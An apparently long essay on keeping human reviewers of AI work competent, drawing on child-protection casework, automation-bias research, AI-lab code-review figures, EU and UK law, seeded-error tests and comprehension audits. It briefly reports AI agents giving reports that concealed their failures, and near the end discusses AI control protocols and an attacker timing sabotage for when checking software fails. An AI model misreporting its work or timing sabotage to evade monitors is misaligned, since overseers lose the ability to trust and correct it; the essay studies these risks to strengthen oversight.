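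AI outputs are also often good, and their quality can matter more than how carefully they are reviewed. Suppose an AI tool makes a mistake in 20 of every 100 documents and a conscientious reviewer catches 16 of them, so four faulty documents get through. If a later version makes a mistake in only 2 of every 100, fewer faulty documents will get through even if the reviewer catches none. Someone who cares only about the number of mistakes should therefore be more interested in improving the tool than the reviewer.

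However, the two remaining mistakes may well be harder to spot than typical ones, or occur in stranger cases, because even a much better tool still makes them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human direction, gave reports that concealed their failures. A reviewer who relies on such a report will miss those failures, however good the agent is on average. The ICS teams faced a similar problem, since Wastell and colleagues point out that the referrals that look irrelevant, or like somebody else's business, are often the ones that contain warning signs of something more serious.

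Social workers could do little to change their tools. A company that builds or buys AI has much more freedom to change what reviewers see, and it can use other software to find the relevant source or compare two versions. But companies may not use that freedom. Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers of AI agents mostly judge success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate issue. An overseer may face a long, fast-moving record of plans, tool choices and intermediate results, which makes it hard to answer even a simple question such as why the agent changed its plan.

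Some AI outputs can be checked automatically, unlike an assessment of a family. An engineer can run a set of tests on a program in seconds. If she approves a faulty program, she may find out the same afternoon, when it crashes. Social workers rarely got such feedback, so code reviewers should find it easier to learn from their mistakes.

But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers who oversaw coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. The developers also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. These short-cuts are sensible most of the time, as was ringing the health visitor about the grandmother's referral. They fail, as an ICS form does, when the problem is one that nobody anticipated.

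### Call workers who overrode a faulty score

The best field evidence comes from work very like the ICS "front door". *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used hundreds of pieces of administrative data to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. It estimated how likely each child was to enter care or to be the subject of another call, and showed the worker the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's score for entering care was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

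Some of the scores were wrong. A fault in the database queries returned zeros for some facts about a family, so the software calculated the score from an incomplete history. Doing this deliberately as an experiment on real children would have been unethical, but the accidental fault let the researchers compare the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have shown. They analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool arrived, leaving out those in which the worker had no real choice.

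The tool did change which referrals the workers sent for investigation. Among cases that the correctly calculated score would have marked as mandatory, the share they sent rose from 58 per cent before the tool arrived to 71 per cent after. The share of all referrals sent for investigation stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county investigated as many as it had the staff for.

But the workers didn't simply follow the tool. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of referrals for investigation if the true score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, they were about as likely to send it for investigation whatever score they saw, even if the score for entering care was more than 12 points too low.

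The workers had less success with scores that were too high, and clearly corrected for them only in the highest range. They sent 66 per cent of all the cases labelled mandatory to investigation, and still sent 57 per cent of those that the software had labelled mandatory by mistake. Perhaps the file made it easier to see that something was missing from a score than that something had inflated it. Workers may also have preferred to err towards investigating, since an unnecessary visit is hard on a family but is unlikely to end in a public inquiry. The direction of the error also mattered in a study of Maryland judges that De-Arteaga and colleagues mention. When human error made a sentencing recommendation wrong, judges were more likely to follow it if it was too lenient towards a violent offender than if it was too harsh.

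The "true" score in Allegheny was only what the tool would have calculated without the fault, and it could be wrong about a particular child. But some independent evidence suggests that the workers were right to override the displayed score. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the social workers who visited the family opened a case for more than half of those the tool had underestimated, and for 15 per cent of the others.

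This is encouraging evidence that people in busy child welfare offices don't inevitably rubber-stamp a machine's output. But the mistake was fairly easy to catch, because the tool had lost parts of a family's history that the worker could still look up. A harder test would be a case in which the reviewer and the machine have the same facts and the machine draws the wrong conclusion from them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues talked to the county's staff about why the workers had done so well. The researchers think it mattered that workers could still hear what the caller had to say and open the original records, and that they had time to do so. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score, so they knew how to interpret the records themselves. Allegheny's workers had kept the time and direct access to the facts that ICS staff in the busiest teams had been losing.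 That fits the predictions about deadlines and contact but doesn't confirm them, because the researchers couldn't remove one of these advantages and see what happened.

The study also can't show whether people who started the job after the tool arrived would be as good at overriding it as those who had worked without it, a question De-Arteaga and colleagues raise. If they wouldn't be, the county's oversight would gradually weaken as the earlier staff left.

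### Approving too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it doesn't flag. Much of the earlier research took place in simulated cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where there is a correct answer that the person could find. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast this with forecasting, where researchers have more often found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake then ignore its forecasts, even when those are more accurate than their own. Deciding which child is at risk is partly a forecast, which may be another reason the Allegheny workers were willing to disagree with the score. Checking a program for faults is more like reading a scan, because there is a correct answer to find, so engineers might be more inclined to trust the machine than call workers were.

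According to the same literature review, complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on a machine, as the ICS would lead us to expect. Holding people accountable seems to reduce the problem. This seems to conflict with the ICS, where the expectation of blame gave social workers a reason to write defensible entries. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on what people are accountable for. A reviewer has more reason to look carefully if she will have to explain a wrong decision than if she will only have to show that she completed the review.

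In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review more recent evidence and conclude that people working with AI often do worse than the person or the AI, whichever is better, would have done alone, mainly because people accept the AI's outputs automatically. The largest study they draw on pooled 106 experiments. Most of those used fairly simple systems that predate today's language models, and their results varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to what a skilled engineer will do with a current model, as Margondai and colleagues acknowledge.

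They also describe a 2025 survey in which Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. That might be complacency or good sense. Someone who asks a reliable tool to fix the grammar in an email doesn't need to think very critically about the result. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed to know which outputs were wrong.

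People who work with AI agents have a further reason to approve things too readily, because the software may keep stopping to ask for permission. Mitchell and colleagues report that users approve one request after another until they no longer pay close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. They also cite developers who had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and found it hard to fix even simple problems. Their paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence is developers' own accounts of being bored, so it can't show how many errors get through. But approval fatigue closely resembles front and backing, the ICS users' habit of skipping the middle of the form.

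Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that the ICS didn't pose. Developers commonly use people's responses to train AI models. If a tired reviewer approves a poor output, that approval may be used in training, and the next model may be more likely to produce similar outputs. A careless signature on an ICS form could mislead the next person who opened the child's file, but it didn't affect how other social workers wrote their assessments.

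Governments have nevertheless relied heavily on human review. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) searched legislation, official guidance, and manuals and court cases about controversial risk tools, including the one in Allegheny County. He found 41 documents that required people to oversee public sector algorithms or advised on how they should do it. These documents show how widely policymakers have adopted human oversight, but they are not evidence that people can do it well.

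Mitchell and colleagues make a similar criticism of the rules for AI agents, citing Green. The rules list what an overseer must be able to do, such as interpret the outputs and intervene, but contain little about whether anyone could realistically do it at every decision. The EU's AI Act expects overseers to remain vigilant about automation bias. That is good advice, but as a requirement it has the same weakness as the ICS question about whether someone had seen the child. An organisation can truthfully record that it told its reviewers to be vigilant, but the record won't show whether they were. If something then goes wrong, the organisation can use "a person approved it" as a defence, just as "we followed procedures" was used before. There doesn't yet seem to be good evidence on whether organisations that use AI will be satisfied with that defence.

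### Engineers who review AI's code

AI laboratories have moved further than most employers from doing work to reviewing it. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the filing that companies must make in the United States before selling shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline, that Claude now writes 90 per cent of its own code, from the filing. More precisely, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report on an amended version of the filing. More important for reviewers, the same report puts the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter at more than 45 times the average for 2024.

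Suppose an engineer spent an hour a day in 2024 reviewing a colleague's work. If she now spent eight hours a day on it, she would have less than 11 minutes for the amount of code that used to get an hour. Either people are reading much less of each change, or software is doing a lot of the reading for them. Both may be reasonable, since much of the extra code could be routine and automatic tests can catch many faults that a person would have spent time looking for. The amount of code is also a crude measure of work, and a company that is selling shares has an interest in showing how productive its AI has made it. Even so, the figures describe conditions in which we would expect hasty review, based on what happened with the ICS, and they probably understate the pressure to come. Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company thinks progress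 is close to speeding up drastically.

Google DeepMind's figures look more reassuring. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that AI had made 91.3 per cent of the laboratory's code changes as of September 2026. But only 11.9 per cent of merge requests, which are proposals to change the shared code, were "fully autonomous". The other 88.1 per cent needed a person to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite part of the work.

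An engineer who repeatedly corrects an AI gets practice that the accountants at AccComp didn't, because their program rarely needed them. So the 88 per cent is some evidence against the idea that engineers are already approving the AI's work without checking it. But 虎嗅网 explains that "fully autonomous" meant fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so the figure measures how often people instructed the AI, not how well they checked its work. An engineer could give five instructions and then approve the program without reading a line, while another could give one, spend the afternoon checking the result, and still have her work counted as autonomous.

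The figure may also soon be out of date. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). As models need less correction, engineers will get less practice from correcting them.

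For now, the need for correction varies widely between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures from OpenAI, whose agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that serves the company's models. A reviewer who handles both kinds of work needs to trust the same agent much less on the code, but might well carry over the trust built up by good monitoring reports. The figures don't show whether any reviewer has done this.

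### Judging work that no test can check

The laboratories most need people to judge work that can't be tested by running it, such as a research proposal, which may take months to prove good or bad. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them. The final test used 92 pairs in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the two scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher.

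Seventeen points is a substantial lead, and it suggests that experts can still add something when they review this sort of work. The test was small, though, and the margin of error for each model was about ten points either way. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

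The 77 per cent also measures only how often experts agree with one another, and they could agree and all be mistaken. No one knows which proposals would have led to good research, so the right answer was whichever proposal the experts had preferred. To estimate agreement, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from a researcher in a different discussion pair and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. When they counted only pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition.

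Experts reached this level of agreement only under good conditions. Their estimated agreement was 53 per cent before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68 per cent after they had discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgments people felt sure of. Choosing proposals with clearly different scores raised it further. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. An expert reading a proposal alone and in a hurry is therefore a much weaker check than the 77 per cent suggests. As in the ICS, how well people judge when they have time to think and talk is a poor guide to how they will judge when rushed.

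Research reviewers also can't rely on poor work looking poor. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six AI models with research that people later published in the same fields. Experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and they rated the AI work closest to the human work in presentation and furthest below it in expected chance of success. A reviewer who judged by the quality of the writing would therefore have relied on the least informative feature.

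The experienced researchers in TASTE, like the call workers in Allegheny, presumably learned much of their judgment before a machine could do the work for them. The engineers who now review Claude's code also mostly learned to program by writing code themselves. Their performance is good evidence about laboratories' current reviewers but much weaker evidence about their successors. The experiment in which developers learned less about a programming library when they used AI gives some reason to worry about how well those successors will learn.

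## How could an organisation keep reviewers competent, and know that it had?

An organisation can give reviewers practice, time and training, but it won't know whether these have worked unless it tests the reviewers. European and British law require competent human review in some circumstances, but neither requires organisations to test for that competence.

### What the law requires

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must make it possible for the people overseeing it to understand its limits, watch for faults and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under *Article 26*, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

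A reviewer who was competent when appointed may not be three years later, so an organisation could arguably breach Article 26 by letting her skill fade. But the article sets no test and no date for retesting. It does require organisations to monitor the AI system and keep its logs for at least six months. An investigator could learn a lot from those logs about what the system did, but little about whether the reviewer would have noticed a mistake. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a piece from a privacy professionals' association, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

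These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates for the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. By October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025, since updated), a European Parliament Research briefing.

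The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to support staff in developing that understanding. An organisation could meet this duty by running a course, even if staff learned nothing from it.

The UK regulates human review of automated decisions mainly through data protection law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision about a person counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If the decision is also significant, the person must be able to contest it and get a human to intervene. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already advised in its guidance on AI that reviewers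 need the authority and competence to overrule the system. It also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

That comes closer than Article 26 to requiring evidence, but the evidence shows only that someone reviewed a decision, and even a conscientious reviewer can do it badly. Neither the Act nor the guidance sets a schedule for retesting reviewers. The rule may also not cover a tool that drafts case notes, because a note isn't itself a decision.

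### Regular work without the AI

Regulators of airlines and nuclear power stations go further. Under the American rules, which Gan and Gan describe, airline pilots can't fly passengers unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months, and one who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take a practical test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary.

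A social work team could adopt something similar by having each person write one assessment in ten without AI. In the Swindon pilot, an assessment took 4 hours without the tool and 1.5 hours with it. At those rates, using the tool for all ten assessments would save 25 hours, and using it for nine would save 22.5. Nobody knows whether one in ten is enough. The evidence that recent practice predicts how well pilots fly by hand supports regular practice, but it doesn't show how much social workers or engineers would need.

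Reviewers can practise on simulated cases. A review that Gan and Gan cite found that medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Simulation also lets an employer choose rare and difficult cases, which a reviewer working through every tenth ordinary assessment might not meet for years. But simulations tend to leave out difficulties that their designers haven't thought of.

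An organisation can easily recommend practice without finding out whether it happens. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it had seen an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. Even with an exact count of the hours, the agency would not have known whether pilots could still fly well.

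### How much skill is enough?

Gan and Gan's September 2026 paper offers a way to work out how much skill an organisation should keep. The organisation decides what share of errors its staff must catch when the checking software is unavailable, then calculates the skill they need to do so. It needs to have this skill before the software fails.

The calculation uses signal detection theory, which allows for the fact that a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. Her score is

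d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs she rejects. The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 5 per cent becomes −1.645. A reviewer who rejects faulty and sound outputs at the same rate scores 0, however many errors she catches.

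If different sources of evidence are independent, their squared scores add up:

d′² (together) = d′² (people without special training) + trained skill + d′² (software)

In one of Gan and Gan's invented examples, staff working alone catch 50 per cent of errors and wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound outputs. This gives them a d′, a measure of how well they tell errors from sound outputs, of 1.645, or 2.71 when squared. People without special training would have a squared d′ of 0.25, so trained skill accounts for the other 2.46. The software adds 6.25, bringing the total to 8.96. With that total, staff using the software catch 91 per cent of errors while still wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of sound outputs.

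If the organisation wanted them to catch 90 per cent without it, they would need a d′ of 1.28 + 1.645, or about 2.93, which squares to 8.56. Subtracting the 0.25 leaves 8.31 units of trained skill, about 3.4 times what they have.

Staff also need enough skill at the start to stay at or above the minimum until new training takes effect. If they lose 10 per cent of their skill each month and training takes four months to have any effect, they must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.37, times the minimum. For the 90 per cent target, that raises the requirement from 8.31 to 11.4. If an organisation waited for a failure before retraining people, the training would come too late to improve the decisions they made before it took effect.

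There are easier ways to meet a target than extra training. If staff in the example accepted a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent while the software was down, they would catch 79 per cent of errors instead of 50, though they would hold up four times as many sound outputs. A software company can often accept those delays, or stop releasing changes for a week, but a child protection team can't stop receiving referrals.

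In the model, requiring staff to catch at least half of all errors during a failure adds about 15 per cent to the combined cost of errors and of keeping staff skilled when the employer uses the best version of the software. With the two weaker versions it adds nothing, because a sensible employer would keep that much skill anyway. But employers may not bear all the harm their errors cause. In the 50 per cent example, an organisation that bore only 30 per cent of the harm would keep only enough skill for its staff to catch 23 per cent of errors. This is a good reason for a regulator to set the minimum, at least where the people harmed by a mistake are not the employer's customers.

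All these figures are invented, including the rate at which skill fades, which may differ greatly between reviewers. An organisation would have to measure its own. The model also assumes that people use the software's evidence properly, but comparing its predictions with test results can show when they don't. In the example, the software alone would catch about 80 per cent of errors, and staff using it should catch 91 per cent. If a test found that staff using the software caught only 80 per cent, at the same false-alarm rate, they would be adding nothing. They might be deferring to the software, or catching only errors that it also catches.

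### Planting mistakes

Seeded errors are the most direct way to get such measurements. Airports already test luggage screeners in a similar way, with software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. Gan and Gan suggest taking AI research that somebody has already verified and planting mistakes in it, such as a wrong sign or an unsuitable statistical test.

An organisation should plant errors in reviewers' ordinary work, with the AI on and the usual queue waiting, and also in tests with the AI off and plenty of time. If a reviewer catches the errors only in the tests, more training is unlikely to help her.

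Consider an invented example. A reviewer checks AI-drafted documents, and 5 per cent of those she sees contain a seeded error. After 50 seeded errors she has caught 40, or 80 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.11

or about 11 percentage points either way. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 per cent, so her manager shouldn't make much of it if a colleague caught 36.

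Detecting a change between two periods takes more seeded errors than measuring one period, because both measurements are uncertain. The table shows how many the organisation would need in each period for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Fall in the share caught | Seeded errors in each period | Outputs reviewed in each period |
|---|---|---|
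| From 80% to 60% | 82 | 1,640 |
| From 80% to 70% | 294 | 5,880 |
| From 80% to 78% | 6,510 | 130,200 |

At ten minutes a document, 1,640 documents take 273 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time reviewing. The seeded ones take up less than 14 of those hours. Writing 82 believable mistakes and making sure that none gets into real use would probably take more work. Even with this many documents, the organisation would detect only a very large fall in the share of mistakes she catches. To detect a fall to 70 per cent, it would need about half a year of her work in each period.

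Ten reviewers could review 164 documents each, or 1,640 in total, in a few days. That would show whether the team had got worse, but each person would have seen only about eight seeded errors, far too few to show which reviewers needed help.

The organisation also has to count false alarms, so it needs cases it knows are clean. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. With 400 clean cases, this falls to 0.16. Somebody has to check each clean case carefully, which adds to the cost.

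A council shouldn't put an invented suicide warning in a real child's record to see whether anyone removes it. It could test reviewers on copies of old cases with the names changed, but a reviewer who knows a case is for practice may take more care than usual. Engineers are easier to test, because their employer can plant a fault in a proposed change and block the change automatically if the reviewer approves it.

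### Asking people to explain the work

A reviewer may catch a sign error without understanding why the experiment was worth running. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test that broader understanding at AI laboratories.

An auditor who is qualified to do the work chooses a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the laboratory trains a model. She studies it without telling the team, then calls them to a meeting at short notice. The team spends up to about ninety minutes explaining what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they interpreted odd results. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. Different people can answer different questions, as long as somebody understands each important part. They don't have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what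 the field already knows.

The auditor tries to establish what the team understood when it approved the work, and anyone who has learned something since then must say so. She gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory must pause releases that depend on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory withdraws the affected releases. Teams can appeal, and the results shouldn't harm individuals' performance reviews.

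At AccComp, the accounting firm whose program worked out clients' fixed assets, an audit of this kind might have exposed the problem years before managers replaced the program. The program's reports were accurate, so an auditor who checked only the reports would have found nothing wrong. But an auditor who asked the accountants how the program tracked the gap between the accounting and tax figures would probably have learned that they didn't know.

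If a share *p* of contributions would fail and the auditors choose *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general collapse in understanding, but poor at finding the one team that no longer understands its work. Auditors can improve their odds by also choosing contributions that look risky.

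Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with two auditors and at least 22 audits. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, excluding the time to train the auditors and give them access. For 22 audits, that is about 45 hours of the auditors' time and 7 hours of the laboratory's per audit. Laboratories could easily pay for this, but may struggle to find enough independent people who can question their researchers.

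No laboratory has tried it. The best support for the mechanism is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A pilot may not settle much, because even if 22 audits found no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 13 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that finding no failures could mean either that the staff understood everything or that the audits were useless.

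There is evidence that ordinary code review has become less thorough. A study of proposed code changes in more than 2,000 public AI projects compared early 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. For changes with no sign of AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of the earlier level. For changes that used AI, comments fell to 36 per cent. A manager who tracked only whether reviews took place would have missed the decline in comments on changes with no sign of AI use.

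Reviewers' attention may have fallen less than the drop in comments per line suggests. The typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code, with 46 per cent as many comments per line, which implies roughly 30 per cent more comments in total. Reviewers may have been working harder and still falling behind. Some of the extra code may also have needed little comment.

### Time to review, and a reason to do it well

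Reviewers who are falling behind need fewer outputs or more time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight. It also separates three aims that organisations often combine: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and doing better together than either the person or the AI could alone. Taking over requires the most unaided skill. An organisation that would shut the system down instead needs much less of that skill, and could spend the money saved on time for checking.

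The cost of protected time is easy to estimate. An organisation that raises review time from five minutes per output to ten needs twice as many reviewers or half as many outputs. The evidence that extra time helps is mostly indirect. In Allegheny County, call workers who had time to open the original records often overrode faulty risk scores, but they had other advantages too. An employer could test the effect by giving reviewers twice as long on randomly chosen batches and comparing how many seeded errors they caught in those batches and in the rest. If the extra time made no difference, the employer could return to five minutes.

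A cap on the number of outputs each reviewer checks is probably safer than a minimum time for each output, because a reviewer can meet the minimum by leaving the document open without reading it.

More time won't help much if the work is too dull to concentrate on. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on that, or to make sure borderline students got a fair mark.

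They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its marks, a real contribution to make and colleagues to consult. Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into twelve considerations for designing the reviewer's screen, using a theory of good work whose five elements are stimulation, mastery, agency, good relationships and tolerable demands. The workshops were a way to learn what reviewers want, which isn't always what makes them accurate. A reviewer who checks only where she thinks the AI is weak will miss errors elsewhere. But it would be easy to let reviewers discuss difficult cases, as the experts in the TASTE study did.

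### When the test becomes the target

A test of reviewers could go the way of the ICS deadlines, which teams sometimes met by marking unfinished assessments as complete.

Suppose a council tests its social workers by planting invented statements in AI-drafted case notes, because such errors are easy to write, and publishes each team's score. Social workers learn to compare every sentence with the transcript, and the share of planted errors they catch rises from 80 to 95 per cent, but they spend less time asking what the draft has left out. They may now be worse at noticing that a boy's remark about his mother's boyfriend is missing, even though their scores have improved.

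Managers can distort the test too. If their own bonuses depend on the score, they have a reason to choose obvious mistakes.

An organisation can make seeded-error tests harder to game. The people who plant the errors shouldn't manage the reviewers, and they should keep changing the kinds of error and include omissions. They can also reuse real mistakes that customers or courts discovered later. The best safeguard is probably to have someone else slowly recheck a random sample of the outputs that reviewers approved. If seeded-error scores rise while the second check keeps finding as many real mistakes, the reviewers have become better at spotting only the planted errors. Rechecking one output in 20, and spending four times as long on each, would add about 20 per cent to the cost of review.

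Keeping the stakes low for individuals also helps, much as Munro wanted councils to report how long they took without having to meet a target. But a test with no consequences for anyone is easy to ignore. Comprehension audits are meant to address this by protecting individuals and penalising the organisation. A team audited just before a launch will still badly want to pass. Short notice and follow-up questions would make cramming harder, and a team that crammed would still learn more about its own work than a social worker did by ticking a box.

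### If AI can do the checking

Efforts to keep human reviewers competent might be misplaced if AI becomes better at reviewing than people are. AI has already taken over much of the reviewing at AI laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Gan and Gan's model can support this view. In it, over a long period that includes software failures, the organisation with the best software misses 8.8 per cent of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0 per cent.

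AI checkers are also much easier to test than people. Detecting a fall from 80 to 78 per cent in the share of errors caught takes about 6,500 seeded errors in each period. That is too many for one person to review, but software could do it routinely, and an organisation could repeat the test every time it updated the checker. It could also use several checkers. If two checkers each miss one error in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in a hundred will get past both.

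However, two checkers may well make related mistakes, particularly if they learned from similar material or rely on the same faulty document. If they miss all the same errors, the second adds nothing. A checker can also fail without anyone noticing, because the work has changed and the checker's old test cases no longer resemble it.

Deliberate sabotage is even harder to catch. Researchers in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm, have proposed that a weaker but trusted model should pick out suspicious outputs for people to audit. Their protocols assume that an audit will expose an attack, but Gan and Gan point out that this depends on how good the auditors are. An attacker could also wait for the checking software to fail, when staff who had relied on very good software would be least able to catch an attack themselves. Staff would need about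 six times the trained skill of those in the 50 per cent example to catch 99 per cent of attempts without the software, at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Few organisations could train people to that standard, so although this is a reason to keep some human skill, it is also a reason to have a second checker or a way to stop the system.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody has shown that it is adequate. This is reasonable when a mistake could be catastrophic. But nobody has shown that human review is adequate either. For ordinary work, it seems fairer to give people and AI the same test and use whichever combination does best.

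Even then, people would have to be able to judge some things for themselves. Somebody has to decide which answers in the test are right. If the organisation takes them from the AI checker, the test will only show that the checker agrees with itself. Somebody also has to recognise when the work has changed enough to need new test cases, and decide whether to stop a system when its checkers disagree. Other judgments are about what the work is for. An AI checker might establish that an assessment includes everything the school and the health visitor said, but people who can be held accountable should decide how much risk justifies taking a child from her parents.

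This might take far fewer people than reviewing every output, but they would have to be very good, because they would set the standard for everyone else's work.
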